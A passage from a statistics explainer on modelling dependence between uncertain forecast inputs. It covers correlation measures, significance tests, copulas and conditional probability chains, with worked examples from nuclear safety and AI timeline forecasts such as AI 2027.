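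The ratio grows quickly as the rate becomes more uncertain. Kim and colleagues studied a coolant accident at Korean nuclear plants that occurs only if two valves rupture and a relief valve stays shut. The rupture rate had an error factor of 50. Using one rate for both valves raised the accident's mean frequency from 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year, a factor of 286.

With a newer dataset, the factor was only 4.3. The newer rate was less uncertain, with an error factor of 18.8, and it had a gamma distribution, which has a thinner upper tail than a lognormal. A lognormal with the same error factor would have given a factor of 24, so the choice of distribution explains much of the difference.

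The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells analysts either to include state-of-knowledge correlation or to justify omitting it as negligible. Growth forecasts have the same kind of correlation when they apply one uncertain rate to several years, which is why a persistent rate gave higher mean growth than independent yearly rates in the earlier five-year example.

### Dependence between quantities and between estimates

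The two valves are physically independent, because a rupture in one doesn't make a rupture in the other more likely. They are dependent in the calculation only because the engineers don't know the rate. By contrast, Zio's 14 components would fail together even if the engineers knew every probability exactly.

Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, distinguish "lower-level" dependence between events from "upper-level" dependence between uncertain estimates of the events' probabilities. They found that upper-level dependence, which analysts generally assume is absent, can greatly change the estimated chance that two events both happen, even if the events are independent.

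For a panel of experts, a similar separation follows from the formula for the covariance of their pooled distribution:

Cov(*X*, *Y*) = average covariance within experts + covariance between the experts' means

With the optimist and the pessimist, the covariance within each expert was zero, so all of the covariance came from the difference between them. It can also come entirely from within each expert. Suppose every expert gives the same two ranges but believes that large budgets would raise both inputs. Their best guesses are then uncorrelated across experts, even though every expert considers the inputs dependent.

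Correlating experts' best guesses can therefore reveal only the covariance between experts. To learn about the rest, the analyst can ask each expert, "If you learned that compute growth would be at the top of your range, would you change your range for algorithmic progress?" An expert who would change it doesn't consider the inputs independent.

### Three correlation coefficients

Suppose five experts give these best guesses, in OOM a year:

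| Expert | Compute growth (x) | Algorithmic progress (y) | Rank of x | Rank of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.8 | 1.1 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's coefficient is the ordinary correlation. If x̄ and ȳ are the means, 0.6 and 0.5, then:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²) = 0.18/√(0.10 × 0.50) = 0.80

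Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient applied to the ranks. If no ranks are tied and d is the difference between an expert's two ranks, it simplifies to:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80

Kendall's coefficient compares every pair of experts. A pair is concordant if the expert with the higher x also has the higher y, and discordant if that expert has the lower y. Of the ten pairs here, only A with B and C with D are discordant:

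τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60

Kendall's figure is lower because it uses a different scale, not because it indicates weaker dependence.

The two rank coefficients depend only on the order of the answers. If expert E had said 2.1 instead of 1.1 for algorithmic progress, Pearson's coefficient would have fallen to 0.76, but the rank coefficients would not have changed. Converting the original answers from OOM to growth factors raises Pearson's coefficient to 0.82 and also doesn't change the rank coefficients.

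Pearson's coefficient also can't always reach −1 or 1. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues calculate that for two events with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, it must lie between −0.33 and 0.76. At 0.76, the rarer event never happens without the other, which is the strongest positive dependence possible.

A scatterplot can reveal patterns that are not apparent from a single correlation coefficient. Lai, Rayner and Hutchinson (1998) mention four well-known datasets by the statistician Francis Anscombe, all with a Pearson coefficient of 0.816. One looks like a line with ordinary scatter, and another is a smooth curve. In a third, a single point creates the whole correlation.

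### Could the pattern be chance?

Five experts could produce a coefficient of 0.80 by luck even if their answers to the two questions were unrelated. For roughly normal data, the usual test converts Pearson's coefficient to:

t = r √((n − 2)/(1 − r²))

Here t is 2.35, which is not significant at the 5% level. With five experts, t would have to exceed 3.18, and unrelated answers would produce a t at least that far from zero only 5% of the time.

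The permutation test doesn't need normal data, and it works with any measure of dependence:

1. Calculate the coefficient for the experts' real pairs of answers.
2. Shuffle the y values among the experts, leaving the x values in place.
3. Recalculate the coefficient, and repeat for every possible ordering or for several thousand random ones.
4. Count the share of orderings whose coefficient is at least as far from zero as the real one. This share is the p-value.

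Five answers can be ordered in 120 ways. Eight of these orderings give a Spearman coefficient of 0.8 or higher, and another eight give −0.8 or lower, so the two-sided p-value for a coefficient of 0.8 is 16/120, or 13%. With a panel this small, only a perfect match between the two rankings or a perfect reversal is significant at 5%.

Shuffling treats the experts as independent of one another. If ten experts come from two research groups and each group shares a view, the panel contains little more than two independent observations. The p-value will then be too small, and the test may indicate dependence that comes only from how the analyst recruited the panel.

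### Dependence without correlation

The coefficients can all be zero even when the inputs are strongly dependent. For example, suppose algorithmic progress is fast when compute is scarce, because researchers have to use it sparingly, and also when it is plentiful, because they can run more experiments. Compute growth is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 OOM a year, and the corresponding rates of algorithmic progress are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7.

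All three coefficients are zero here, even though compute growth completely determines algorithmic progress. The sum has a 33% chance of exceeding 1.4, compared with 22% if the two inputs were independent with the same marginal distributions.

Distance correlation can detect this kind of relationship. It measures whether observations that are far apart on one input also tend to be far apart on the other. Let a_ij be the distance |x_i − x_j| between observations i and j, and b_ij the distance |y_i − y_j|. The calculation first adjusts each distance for the averages in its row and column:

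A_ij = a_ij − mean of row i − mean of column j + mean of all the a values

The same step turns b_ij into B_ij. The squared distance covariance is then the average product:

dCov²(x, y) = (1/n²) Σ A_ij B_ij

Distance correlation rescales this to lie between 0 and 1:

dCor = √( dCov²(x, y) / √(dCov²(x, x) × dCov²(y, y)) )

It is 0.56 for the three pairs of values above. For the full distributions of two inputs with finite means, it is zero only if the inputs are independent.

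The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) works in much the same way but replaces distance with similarity. A common choice for the similarity of observations i and j is:

k_ij = exp(−(x_i − x_j)² / (2w²))

The width w determines how close two values must be to count as similar. HSIC is the average product of the similarities for x and y, after the same adjustment for row and column averages. With this similarity measure, it too is zero in the full distribution only if x and y are independent. If w is far too large, all observations count as similar, and if it is far too small, none do, so analysts often set it to the median distance. HSIC has no natural scale. In the example it is only 0.014, with widths of 0.2 for compute and 0.4 for algorithms, although the dependence is as strong as it could be.

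In small samples both measures tend to be above zero even for independent inputs, so the analyst needs a permutation test to interpret them. The test can easily miss the U-shaped relationship. If nine experts' answers follow it exactly, with three experts at each level of compute growth, 25% of shuffles give a distance correlation at least as high as the real one. With 15 experts, five at each level, the share falls to 3.4%. Pearson's coefficient would stay at zero with any number of experts. It is still usually the better choice for a straight-line relationship, because a test for every form of dependence tends to need more data to detect any particular form.

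### What a small panel can miss

Power is the chance that a test detects dependence of a given strength. Rearranging the formula for t gives the smallest Pearson coefficient that counts as significant:

r = t/√(t² + n − 2)

With ten experts, t must exceed 2.31 at the 5% level, so the coefficient must be above 0.63 or below −0.63. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation ρ in roughly normal data, the number of experts has to be about:

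n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84)/z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True correlation | Experts needed for 80% power | Chance that ten experts are enough to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 85 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 783 | 6% |

Passing the test does not establish independence. If the true correlation is 0.3, a test with a panel of ten will miss it about seven times in eight. Yet a correlation of that size between each pair of ten equal inputs nearly doubles the spread of their sum, compared with independent inputs.

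A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict of "not significant". Lai and colleagues warn that a coefficient from a small sample can be totally misleading unless the reader also considers its likely sampling error. If ten experts' answers have a correlation of 0.1, the 95% interval for the true value runs from −0.57 to 0.69. In the running example, the standard deviation of *S* would be 0.144 at the lower end and 0.266 at the upper end, compared with 0.208 under independence. The analyst can run the forecast at both ends of the interval to show how little the test has ruled out.

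Testing many pairs of inputs risks finding correlations that aren't real. Six inputs form 15 pairs, so if the inputs and the tests are all independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one pair will look significant at the 5% level. An analyst who tests every pair and models only the significant ones will probably include some accidental correlations and leave out some real ones.

### Trends that correlate by accident

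Historical data don't depend on the size of a panel, but two quantities can be correlated in them just because both rose or fell over the same period. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule reported a correlation of 0.95 between the death rate in England and Wales and the share of marriages there that took place in the Church of England. Both had fallen between 1866 and 1911, with no plausible causal link between them.

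Any two series with steady trends will show a similar correlation. Suppose that over ten years the logarithm of training compute rises by 0.7 OOM a year and the logarithm of the algorithmic gain by 0.5. Each also varies around its trend from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, independently of the other. The correlation between the two series will be about 0.97, because the trends account for nearly all of their variation.

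The same thing happens without a steady trend. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus an independent random step, so the series can drift up or down for long periods. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of independent random walks and used ordinary regression to test each pair for a relationship. A test at the 5% level should have found one in about 5% of cases, but it did so in about three-quarters. The test treats 50 yearly values as 50 independent observations, but each value in a random walk is mostly a repeat of the one before.

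Differencing is the usual remedy. Instead of comparing the levels x_t and y_t, the analyst compares their changes:

Δx_t = x_t − x_(t−1) and Δy_t = y_t − y_(t−1)

Differencing turns a steady trend into a constant, which can't create a correlation, and turns a random walk back into independent steps. Differenced series are also the right ones to compare for a growth forecast, because its inputs are growth rates. The test is whether algorithms improved unusually fast in the years when compute grew unusually fast, which we can't tell just from the fact that both rose over time.

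Differencing makes measurement error more important, because each change contains the errors of two levels. Suppose the true yearly growth rates of the two inputs have a correlation of 0.6 and each has a standard deviation of 0.1 OOM. If every level also has an independent measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.1 OOM, the errors add a variance of 0.02 to each change, while true growth contributes 0.01. The expected correlation between the measured changes falls to 0.6 × 0.01/0.03, or 0.2. By the earlier formula, detecting a correlation of this size would take about 194 pairs of yearly changes. Comparing changes within the same year can also miss a delayed effect, such as new data centres that help researchers only a year later.

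Differencing also discards information about the long-run rates. Suppose one investment boom greatly raised both average growth rates. The correlation between yearly changes measures only how growth varies around those averages, so it could still be zero. A single history contains one average rate for compute and one for algorithms, and no test can find a correlation from one pair of numbers. If the experts' bounds describe uncertainty about a lasting rate, even an excellent yearly dataset can't show whether the two inputs are independent.

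### Optimism across questions

The panel problem arose in a 2022 estimate of the risk that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe. The analyst surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. They gave a probability for each of six successive steps towards the catastrophe, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Each of the simulation's 5,000 runs picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. Because it picked separately for each step, the simulation treated people's answers to different steps as independent.

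Critics suspected a general factor of optimism, meaning that some people give lower probabilities at every step. One critic imagined a person who gives 10% for each of the six steps and another who gives 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Picking each step's probability at random from the two people gives an average of 2.6%, because most combinations mix high and low answers that neither person would accept together.

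The analyst checked the correlations between respondents' answers and found more than chance would produce. More were positive than negative, and most involved the step about whether it will be easy to align AI (make it pursue the goals people intend). The analyst accepted this as some evidence of a general optimism factor, but said the results were likely to be robust to correlations of the size observed. With 42 respondents, though, a test has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between two steps only if the correlation is about 0.42 or larger.

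In a simpler check, the critics multiplied each respondent's own six answers. This raised the average risk from 9.6% to 17.3%. The geometric mean of the odds, which is less sensitive to high-risk answers, rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Missing answers may explain some of the difference. The analyst thought an error of this size was acceptable for a risk that is uncertain by orders of magnitude. That is a fair defence of the distribution's broad shape, but not of its mean, which the independence assumption may have cut almost in half.

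The lowest answers are further evidence of dependence. All 19 probabilities below 10% came from ten of the 42 respondents, and three of those ten gave three or more each. If low answers had been spread independently across respondents and the six steps, about 0.3 respondents would be expected to give three or more.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern in a much larger group when it reviewed a survey of 421 people who had forecast AI progress in 2025. The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People who expected this before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, than those who expected it later.

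This link isn't automatic, because, as Epoch AI points out, someone might expect rapid gains on benchmarks but think they are weak evidence of how soon machines will replace workers. Combining the two groups' answers at random would produce mixtures of views that few people hold. Forecasters with later dates scored slightly better on the benchmark questions for 2025, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.39), so the results also gave little reason to discard either group.

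Models that do well on mathematics and computer-use tests also tend to do well on the other three benchmarks in the survey, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying capability. If so, a forecaster who misjudges that capability would be wrong in the same direction on every benchmark. The median forecast was too low on four of the five and too high on the other. That is consistent with a shared error, but five independent errors, each equally likely to go either way, would split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time.

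## Modelling correlation between inputs

Suppose an analyst has concluded, from a test or from knowledge of a shared cause, that compute growth (*X*) and algorithmic progress (*Y*) are dependent. The experts' bounds fix the marginal distribution of each input. The analyst needs a joint distribution that keeps both marginals and adds the right amount of dependence.

### Sklar's theorem

In 1959 the mathematician Abe Sklar proved that every joint distribution splits into its marginals and a separate function, the copula, that holds all the dependence. Let F(x, y) be the chance that *X* is at or below x and *Y* is at or below y. Then there is a copula C for which:

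F(x, y) = C(F_X(x), F_Y(y))

The converse of the theorem also holds, so joining any two marginals with any copula gives a valid joint distribution. The copula takes two percentiles, u and v, each between 0 and 1, and gives the probability that *X* is at or below its percentile u and *Y* is at or below its percentile v.

| Dependence | C(u, v) | Chance that both inputs are below their medians |
|---|---|---|
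| Perfect negative | u + v − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0% |
| Independence | u × v | 25% |
| Perfect positive | the smaller of u and v | 50% |

Families of copulas with an adjustable parameter lie between these cases. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, use Frank's family, which approaches independence as its parameter approaches zero and gives higher correlations as the parameter grows. They join a beta input to a lognormal one at three levels of correlation without changing either marginal. Only one copula fits a given joint distribution if the inputs are continuous, but if they are discrete, the theorem fixes the copula only at the percentiles the inputs can take.

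A copula with a density c changes the convolution formula in one place:

f_S(s) = ∫ c(F_X(s − t), F_Y(t)) f_X(s − t) f_Y(t) dt

If the inputs are independent, c is 1 everywhere and the formula is ordinary convolution. Otherwise c gives more weight to some pairs of values and less to others. An analyst with two inputs on a grid can still add up the pairs, after multiplying each pair's probability under independence by its weight. The fast Fourier transform no longer works, because it requires each pair's probability to be the product of the two values' separate probabilities.

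### Drawing from a Gaussian copula

The most common choice in practice is the Gaussian copula, which borrows the dependence between correlated normal quantities. An analyst can sample from it without writing down C at all:

1. Draw two independent normal values, e₁ and e₂, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Set z₁ = e₁ and z₂ = ρe₁ + √(1 − ρ²)e₂, which gives z₁ and z₂ a correlation of ρ.
2. Convert each to a percentile, u = Φ(z₁) and v = Φ(z₂).
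3. Read *X* off its own distribution at percentile u, and *Y* off its own at percentile v.
4. Add the two, and repeat several thousand times.

If ρ = 0.5 and the first draw gives e₁ = 0.8 and e₂ = −0.3, then z₁ is 0.8 and z₂ is 0.14, which are the 79th and 56th percentiles. In the running example, those percentiles give *X* = 0.715 and *Y* = 0.533, so *S* is 1.249 OOM a year. Each percentile taken alone is uniform between 0 and 1, so the procedure leaves both marginals exactly as the experts gave them.

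The correlation between the inputs is not quite the 0.5 that the analyst typed in. For two uniform inputs, it is:

(6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2) = 0.483

The covariance is then 0.483 × 0.115 × 0.173 = 0.0097, and the variance of *S* is 0.0433 + 2 × 0.0097 = 0.0626. The standard deviation rises from 0.208 under independence to 0.250. The chance that *S* exceeds 1.4 rises from 8.3% to 14%, roughly halfway to the 20% found under perfect positive dependence.

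With more than two inputs, the analyst sets a correlation for every pair and draws one normal value for each input. The inputs can also be values of one quantity in successive years. Zhang, Torkkola and colleagues (2025) use a copula in this way for forecasting models that predict a separate distribution for each future time step. The copula turns those distributions into whole paths with realistic correlations between steps, using much less computation than generating each path one step at a time.

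### A hidden factor and conditional convolution

A copula describes how two inputs move together without giving a reason. A common-factor model starts from the reason. It assumes that one hidden variable, such as the level of investment in AI, moves several inputs, and that the inputs are independent once its value is fixed. Convolution then works separately for each value of the factor. If the factor is in state k with probability p_k, then:

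F_S(s) = Σ p_k ∫ F_X|k(s − t) dF_Y|k(t)

Here F_X|k and F_Y|k are the distributions of the inputs in state k. In this method, called conditional convolution, we fix the factor, convolve the inputs, and then average the results over the factor.

Suppose that investment is equally likely to be slow or fast. Compute growth depends on it strongly, and algorithmic progress less so:

| | Slow investment | Fast investment |
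|---|---|---|
| Compute growth (*X*) | uniform on 0.4 to 0.6 | uniform on 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Chance that *Y* is in its upper half, 0.5 to 0.8 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Mean of *S* | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| Chance that *S* exceeds 1.4 | 0% | 22% |

*Y* is uniform within each half of its range. Under slow investment, *X* is at most 0.6 and *Y* at most 0.8, so *S* can't exceed 1.4. Under fast investment, *Y* is in its upper half with probability 2/3. *S* can exceed 1.4 only in that case, and does so a third of the time, so the probability is 2/3 × 1/3 = 22%. Averaging over the two states gives 11%.

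The two columns average to the same marginals as in the running example, with *X* uniform on 0.4 to 0.8 and *Y* uniform on 0.2 to 0.8. Averaging first and then convolving would give 8.3%, as it did with the optimist and the pessimist. In this model the correlation between *X* and *Y* is 0.25, and the standard deviation of *S* is 0.231.

The factor model is also easy to update. If news about data centre construction raises the probability of fast investment to 80%, the chance of exceeding 1.4 becomes 0.8 × 22%, or about 18%, without any new convolution. An analyst who had only a correlation of 0.25 would not know how to use that news.

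A factor can also take a continuous range of values, and one such model reproduces the Gaussian copula. Let M be a normal factor with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and give each input i its own independent normal noise ε_i:

z_i = √ρ M + √(1 − ρ) ε_i

Any two of these z values have a correlation of ρ. Once M equals m, the distribution of *X* is:

F_X|m(x) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(F_X(x)) − √ρ m) / √(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.5 and M one standard deviation above its mean, the median of each input moves to its original 76th percentile, which is 0.70 for *X* and 0.66 for *Y*. An analyst can divide the range of M into 50 cells, run a convolution for each and average the results. The work grows with the number of cells but not with the number of pairs of inputs, so the method stays practical for sums of many inputs in which every pair has the same correlation.

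### Reordering independent draws

Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover published a method in 1982 for adding rank correlation to existing draws. The analyst first draws each input independently and puts the draws in a table with one column per input. The analyst then fills a second table of the same size with normal values that have the target correlation, and reorders the draws in each column of the first table to match the ranks in the same column of the second. For example, if the third-largest value in a column of the second table is in row seven, the third-largest draw of that input moves to row seven.

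Reordering changes which draws occur together but not the draws themselves, so each input's marginal distribution is unchanged. The method doesn't require a formula for any input, which helps when one of them is the output of another simulation. Because the second table holds normal values, the result has roughly the dependence of a Gaussian copula, including its behaviour in the tails.

### What one coefficient leaves out

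Two copulas can have the same correlation and still differ in how often extreme values coincide. The t copula is the usual comparison for the Gaussian. To draw from it, the analyst divides the correlated normals z₁ and z₂ by the same random number, √(W/ν), where W has a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. The analyst then converts the results to percentiles using Student's t distribution instead of the normal. A small divisor pushes both values far from zero at once. This happens more often when ν is small, and the t copula approaches the Gaussian as ν grows.

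Both copulas in the table below use ρ = 0.5 and have a Kendall coefficient of 0.33. The table gives the chance that *Y* is above a given percentile when *X* is above the same percentile.

| Percentile | Independent | Gaussian | t with ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 99th | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 99.9th | 0.1% | 5.4% | 26% |

As the percentile rises further, the Gaussian figure falls towards zero and the t figure towards 25%. Under a Gaussian copula with any correlation below 1, sufficiently extreme values of the two inputs rarely occur together. A t copula makes the extremes dependent even at ρ = 0, where the figure levels off at 8% for ν = 4.

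In the running example, the chance that *S* exceeds 1.4 is 14% under either copula, but the copulas differ near the top of the range. The chance that *S* exceeds 1.58 is 0.08% under independence, 0.6% under the Gaussian copula and 0.9% under the t copula. Modelling dependence with the Gaussian copula raises this probability by a factor of about seven, and switching to the t copula raises it by another half. A panel of ten experts doesn't provide enough information to choose ν, so an analyst who needs a probability this far into the tail should report the results from both copulas.

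The Gaussian and t copulas also link high extremes as tightly as low ones. A collapse in funding might stop compute growth and algorithmic progress together, while a boom might raise only compute because training researchers takes time. The Clayton copula suits that case better because it links low values more tightly than high ones. No single correlation coefficient can distinguish that case from the opposite one, where high values are linked more tightly.

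### Asking experts for a correlation

When data are too scarce to estimate a correlation, the analyst has to ask experts for one. Morales-Nápoles (2014) describes several ways to do this. One is to ask for the rank correlation directly. In others, the analyst asks for a probability and calculates the correlation from it.

Werner, Hanea and Morales, in *Expert Judgement in Health*, give a typical wording for the second kind. The expert supposes that *Y* has turned out above their median for it, and states the probability that *X* is above its median too. An answer of 50% means independence. If the analyst assumes a Gaussian copula, an answer of p converts to:

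ρ = sin(π(p − 1/2))

| Expert's answer | Implied ρ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 |
| 67% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

A question about concordance uses the same conversion. The expert estimates the probability that, of two years picked at random, the one with faster compute growth also had faster algorithmic progress. For both questions, changing the answer from 60% to 75% more than doubles the implied correlation, and few people can justify choosing one of those numbers over the other.

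In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) compared six methods in two experiments. Asking directly for a correlation was more accurate than the other methods. People also found it easier, their answers varied less, and it avoided the mathematically impossible answers that some other methods produced. Werner and colleagues point out that conditional probability was among the worst performers. These results are encouraging for an analyst who wants to ask one short question. But accuracy can be measured only for pairs of quantities whose true correlation is known, which rules out two growth rates over the next five years.

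*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* reports that averaging across more experts or more methods can improve the accuracy of an assessed correlation, with diminishing returns. Adding experts generally helps much more than adding methods, so asking five people one question is likely to be more useful than asking one person five versions of it.

The analyst also has to enter the answer on the right scale. A Spearman coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to ρ = 0.52 in a Gaussian copula, so entering 0.5 is harmless, but a Kendall coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to ρ = 0.71, and entering 0.5 would understate the dependence considerably.

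With three or more inputs, an expert may give correlations that are plausible for each pair but inconsistent as a set. If the first input has a correlation of 0.9 with each of two others, those two must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. If the expert gives 0.2 for that pair, no joint distribution has all three correlations, and the sampling procedure will fail. A common-factor model avoids this problem because correlations that come from shared causes are always consistent.

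Each expert's correlation estimate leaves out the covariance that comes from disagreement between experts. To include it, the analyst can apply each expert's correlation to that expert's own ranges and then average the resulting forecasts.

### The correlated gaps in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Its supporting research includes *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which predicts when a leading company will have a superhuman coder. It defines this as an AI system that can do the coding work of the company's best engineer, 30 times faster and in large numbers. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch also contributed to the forecast.

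One of their two models, called benchmarks-and-gaps, is a sum of uncertain inputs. It starts with the date when AI systems roughly match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then lists the gaps between such a system and a superhuman coder. Each forecaster gives an 80% interval for the months needed to cross each gap at the 2024 rate of progress. The simulation adds these times, then converts the total to calendar time, allowing for AI systems that speed up research.

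One gap, for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, comes from its own simulation. The other six are lognormal, so the median of each is the square root of the product of its bounds. Eli Lifland's estimates, in months, were:

| Gap | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex codebases | 0.5 | 3.0 | 18 |
| Working without external feedback | 0.8 | 6.0 | 45 |
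| Several interacting projects | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6 |
| Cost and speed | 1 | 6.9 | 48 |
| Everything else | 1 | 5.5 | 30 |
| Total under perfect positive dependence | 4.3 | 24.5 | 151 |

*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the Alignment Forum version of the forecast, explains in a footnote that the simulation samples percentiles from a multivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7. This is a Gaussian copula with less than perfect dependence. The correlation is positive because the difficulties of the different capabilities are probably related. The value of 0.7 was a judgement, and the forecast offers no data for it. When Lifland revised the two models in May 2025, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* listed how far each of seven changes had moved the median, but none of them changed this correlation.

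In the common-factor form, 0.7 means that one general difficulty accounts for 70% of the variance in the logarithm of each gap, and causes peculiar to that gap account for the other 30%. The standard formulas for lognormal quantities then give the following for the total of Lifland's six gaps:

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.7 | Perfect positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (months) | 68 | 68 | 68 |
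| Standard deviation (months) | 100 | 146 | 185 |
| Chance that all six gaps are below their 10th percentiles | 0.0001% | 1.4% | 10% |

The mean is far above the median because lognormal gaps this wide have very long upper tails. To estimate percentiles at 0.7, we can fix the common factor, which makes the six gaps independent, then approximate their sum by a lognormal and average over the factor. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are roughly 6, 30 and 150 months.

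The 90th percentile is thus almost the same as under perfect dependence, while the 10th is about 50% higher. One very long gap can push the total past 150 months regardless of the others, but a total of four months requires all six gaps to be short. So for this forecast, the correlation matters most for the chance that superhuman coders arrive very soon, which is also the part that drew the most attention.

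Using a single correlation coefficient for every pair of gaps is a strong simplification. Lifland expected the gap for interacting projects to be small because its skills overlap with those for complex codebases, which suggests that these two gaps are more closely related than most. FutureSearch's forecasters gave a reason why some gaps might be negatively correlated. They thought AI systems would probably be good at planning by the time they reached two earlier milestones, but if they weren't, poor planning could become the main bottleneck later. Crossing the earlier gaps quickly would then make a later one longer. A common factor that lengthens or shortens every gap can't represent this.

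The coefficient also applies to the logarithms of the gaps, not to the gaps in months. For the two widest gaps, feedback and cost, a correlation of 0.7 between the logarithms gives a rank correlation of 0.68 but an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of only 0.44 between the times in months. Anyone who disagrees with 0.7 should therefore first check which of these correlations they have in mind.

### Later models of AI timelines

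In December 2025, the group behind *AI 2027* replaced its models with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model simulates how compute, human researchers and AI systems together drive progress, rather than adding up gaps as before. It is run in a Monte Carlo simulation with different parameter settings. The modellers specified correlations between the parameters that govern how quickly AI systems improve at coding and those that govern how quickly they improve at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

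In the simulations, the earlier a superhuman coder arrives, the faster progress tends to be afterwards. One measure of this progress is how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes compared with the previous doubling, if only research taste improves. These doublings speed up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. The specified correlations are only part of the reason. Some parameters raise the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, so they would link early arrival to fast progress even if the simulation drew every parameter independently.

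Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, isn't sure that the speed of progress before the milestone is positively correlated with the speed after it. If the milestone comes late, a vast amount of compute will have accumulated by then, and progress afterwards could be extremely fast. That would make the correlation negative. Running more simulations can't settle the question, because it is about how the world works.

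By contrast, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, draws every parameter independently from a triangular distribution in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It then calculates some of the model's quantities from these draws, and two of these quantities are no longer independent of each other.

The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model adds a different kind of dependence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the model estimates when AI will automate coding in three ways, by extrapolating the length of coding tasks AI systems can complete, the speed-up programmers get from AI, or the revenue of AI companies. Each modeller assigns weights to the three methods, and the forecast is a mixture of the methods' results with those weights. This is a common-factor model whose hidden factor is the choice of method.

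Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods "independently" gave basically the same answer. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because one person chose the parameters for all three methods. The modellers tried not to look at results while choosing, but the update acknowledges a possible subconscious bias towards existing views. The methods also use the same projection of effective compute, so an error in it would shift all three dates.

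### Chains of conditional probabilities

Some forecasts need no correlation coefficient because they ask for each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If A₁ to A_n are the steps, the chain rule of probability gives:

P(all steps) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A_n given all the earlier steps)

This is exact however the inputs depend on each other. The same approach works for quantities. For example, an analyst can ask for bounds on compute growth, then for one set of bounds on algorithmic progress if compute growth falls in the lower half of its range and another if it falls in the upper half.

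Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a chain of ten probabilities in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

| Step by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms exist | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
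| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Their geometric mean is 58%, and it would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%.

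Critics objected that multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the steps are independent, and that many of the steps are positively correlated. Cheap AGI and a large enough supply of chips, for example, are likely to come together. The authors agreed that such steps are massively correlated, but replied that each probability is already conditional on the earlier steps. Their probability for chips and power would be much lower than 46% if they didn't assume the world was already on course for AGI. The conditioning also lowers some probabilities, since they expect the risks of war and strict regulation to rise once AGI is close.

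The reply is mathematically correct, and the simple form of the objection fails. The remaining question is whether people can condition strongly enough. Suppose the world is equally likely to be easy, where every step has a 90% chance, or hard, where every step has a 30% chance. Each of ten steps then has a 60% chance on its own, and multiplying these gives 0.6%. The true chance that all ten happen is 17%, nearly all of it from the easy world.

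The chain rule also gives the right answer here, but only if the forecaster raises the probability of each step to reflect the success of the earlier ones. The first step has a probability of 60%. Success there is evidence for the easy world, so the second has 75%, the third 84%, and later ones approach 90%. A forecaster who considers only each step's own merits and its direct links to the others will miss this effect, and the product will be far too low even though each number looks reasonable.

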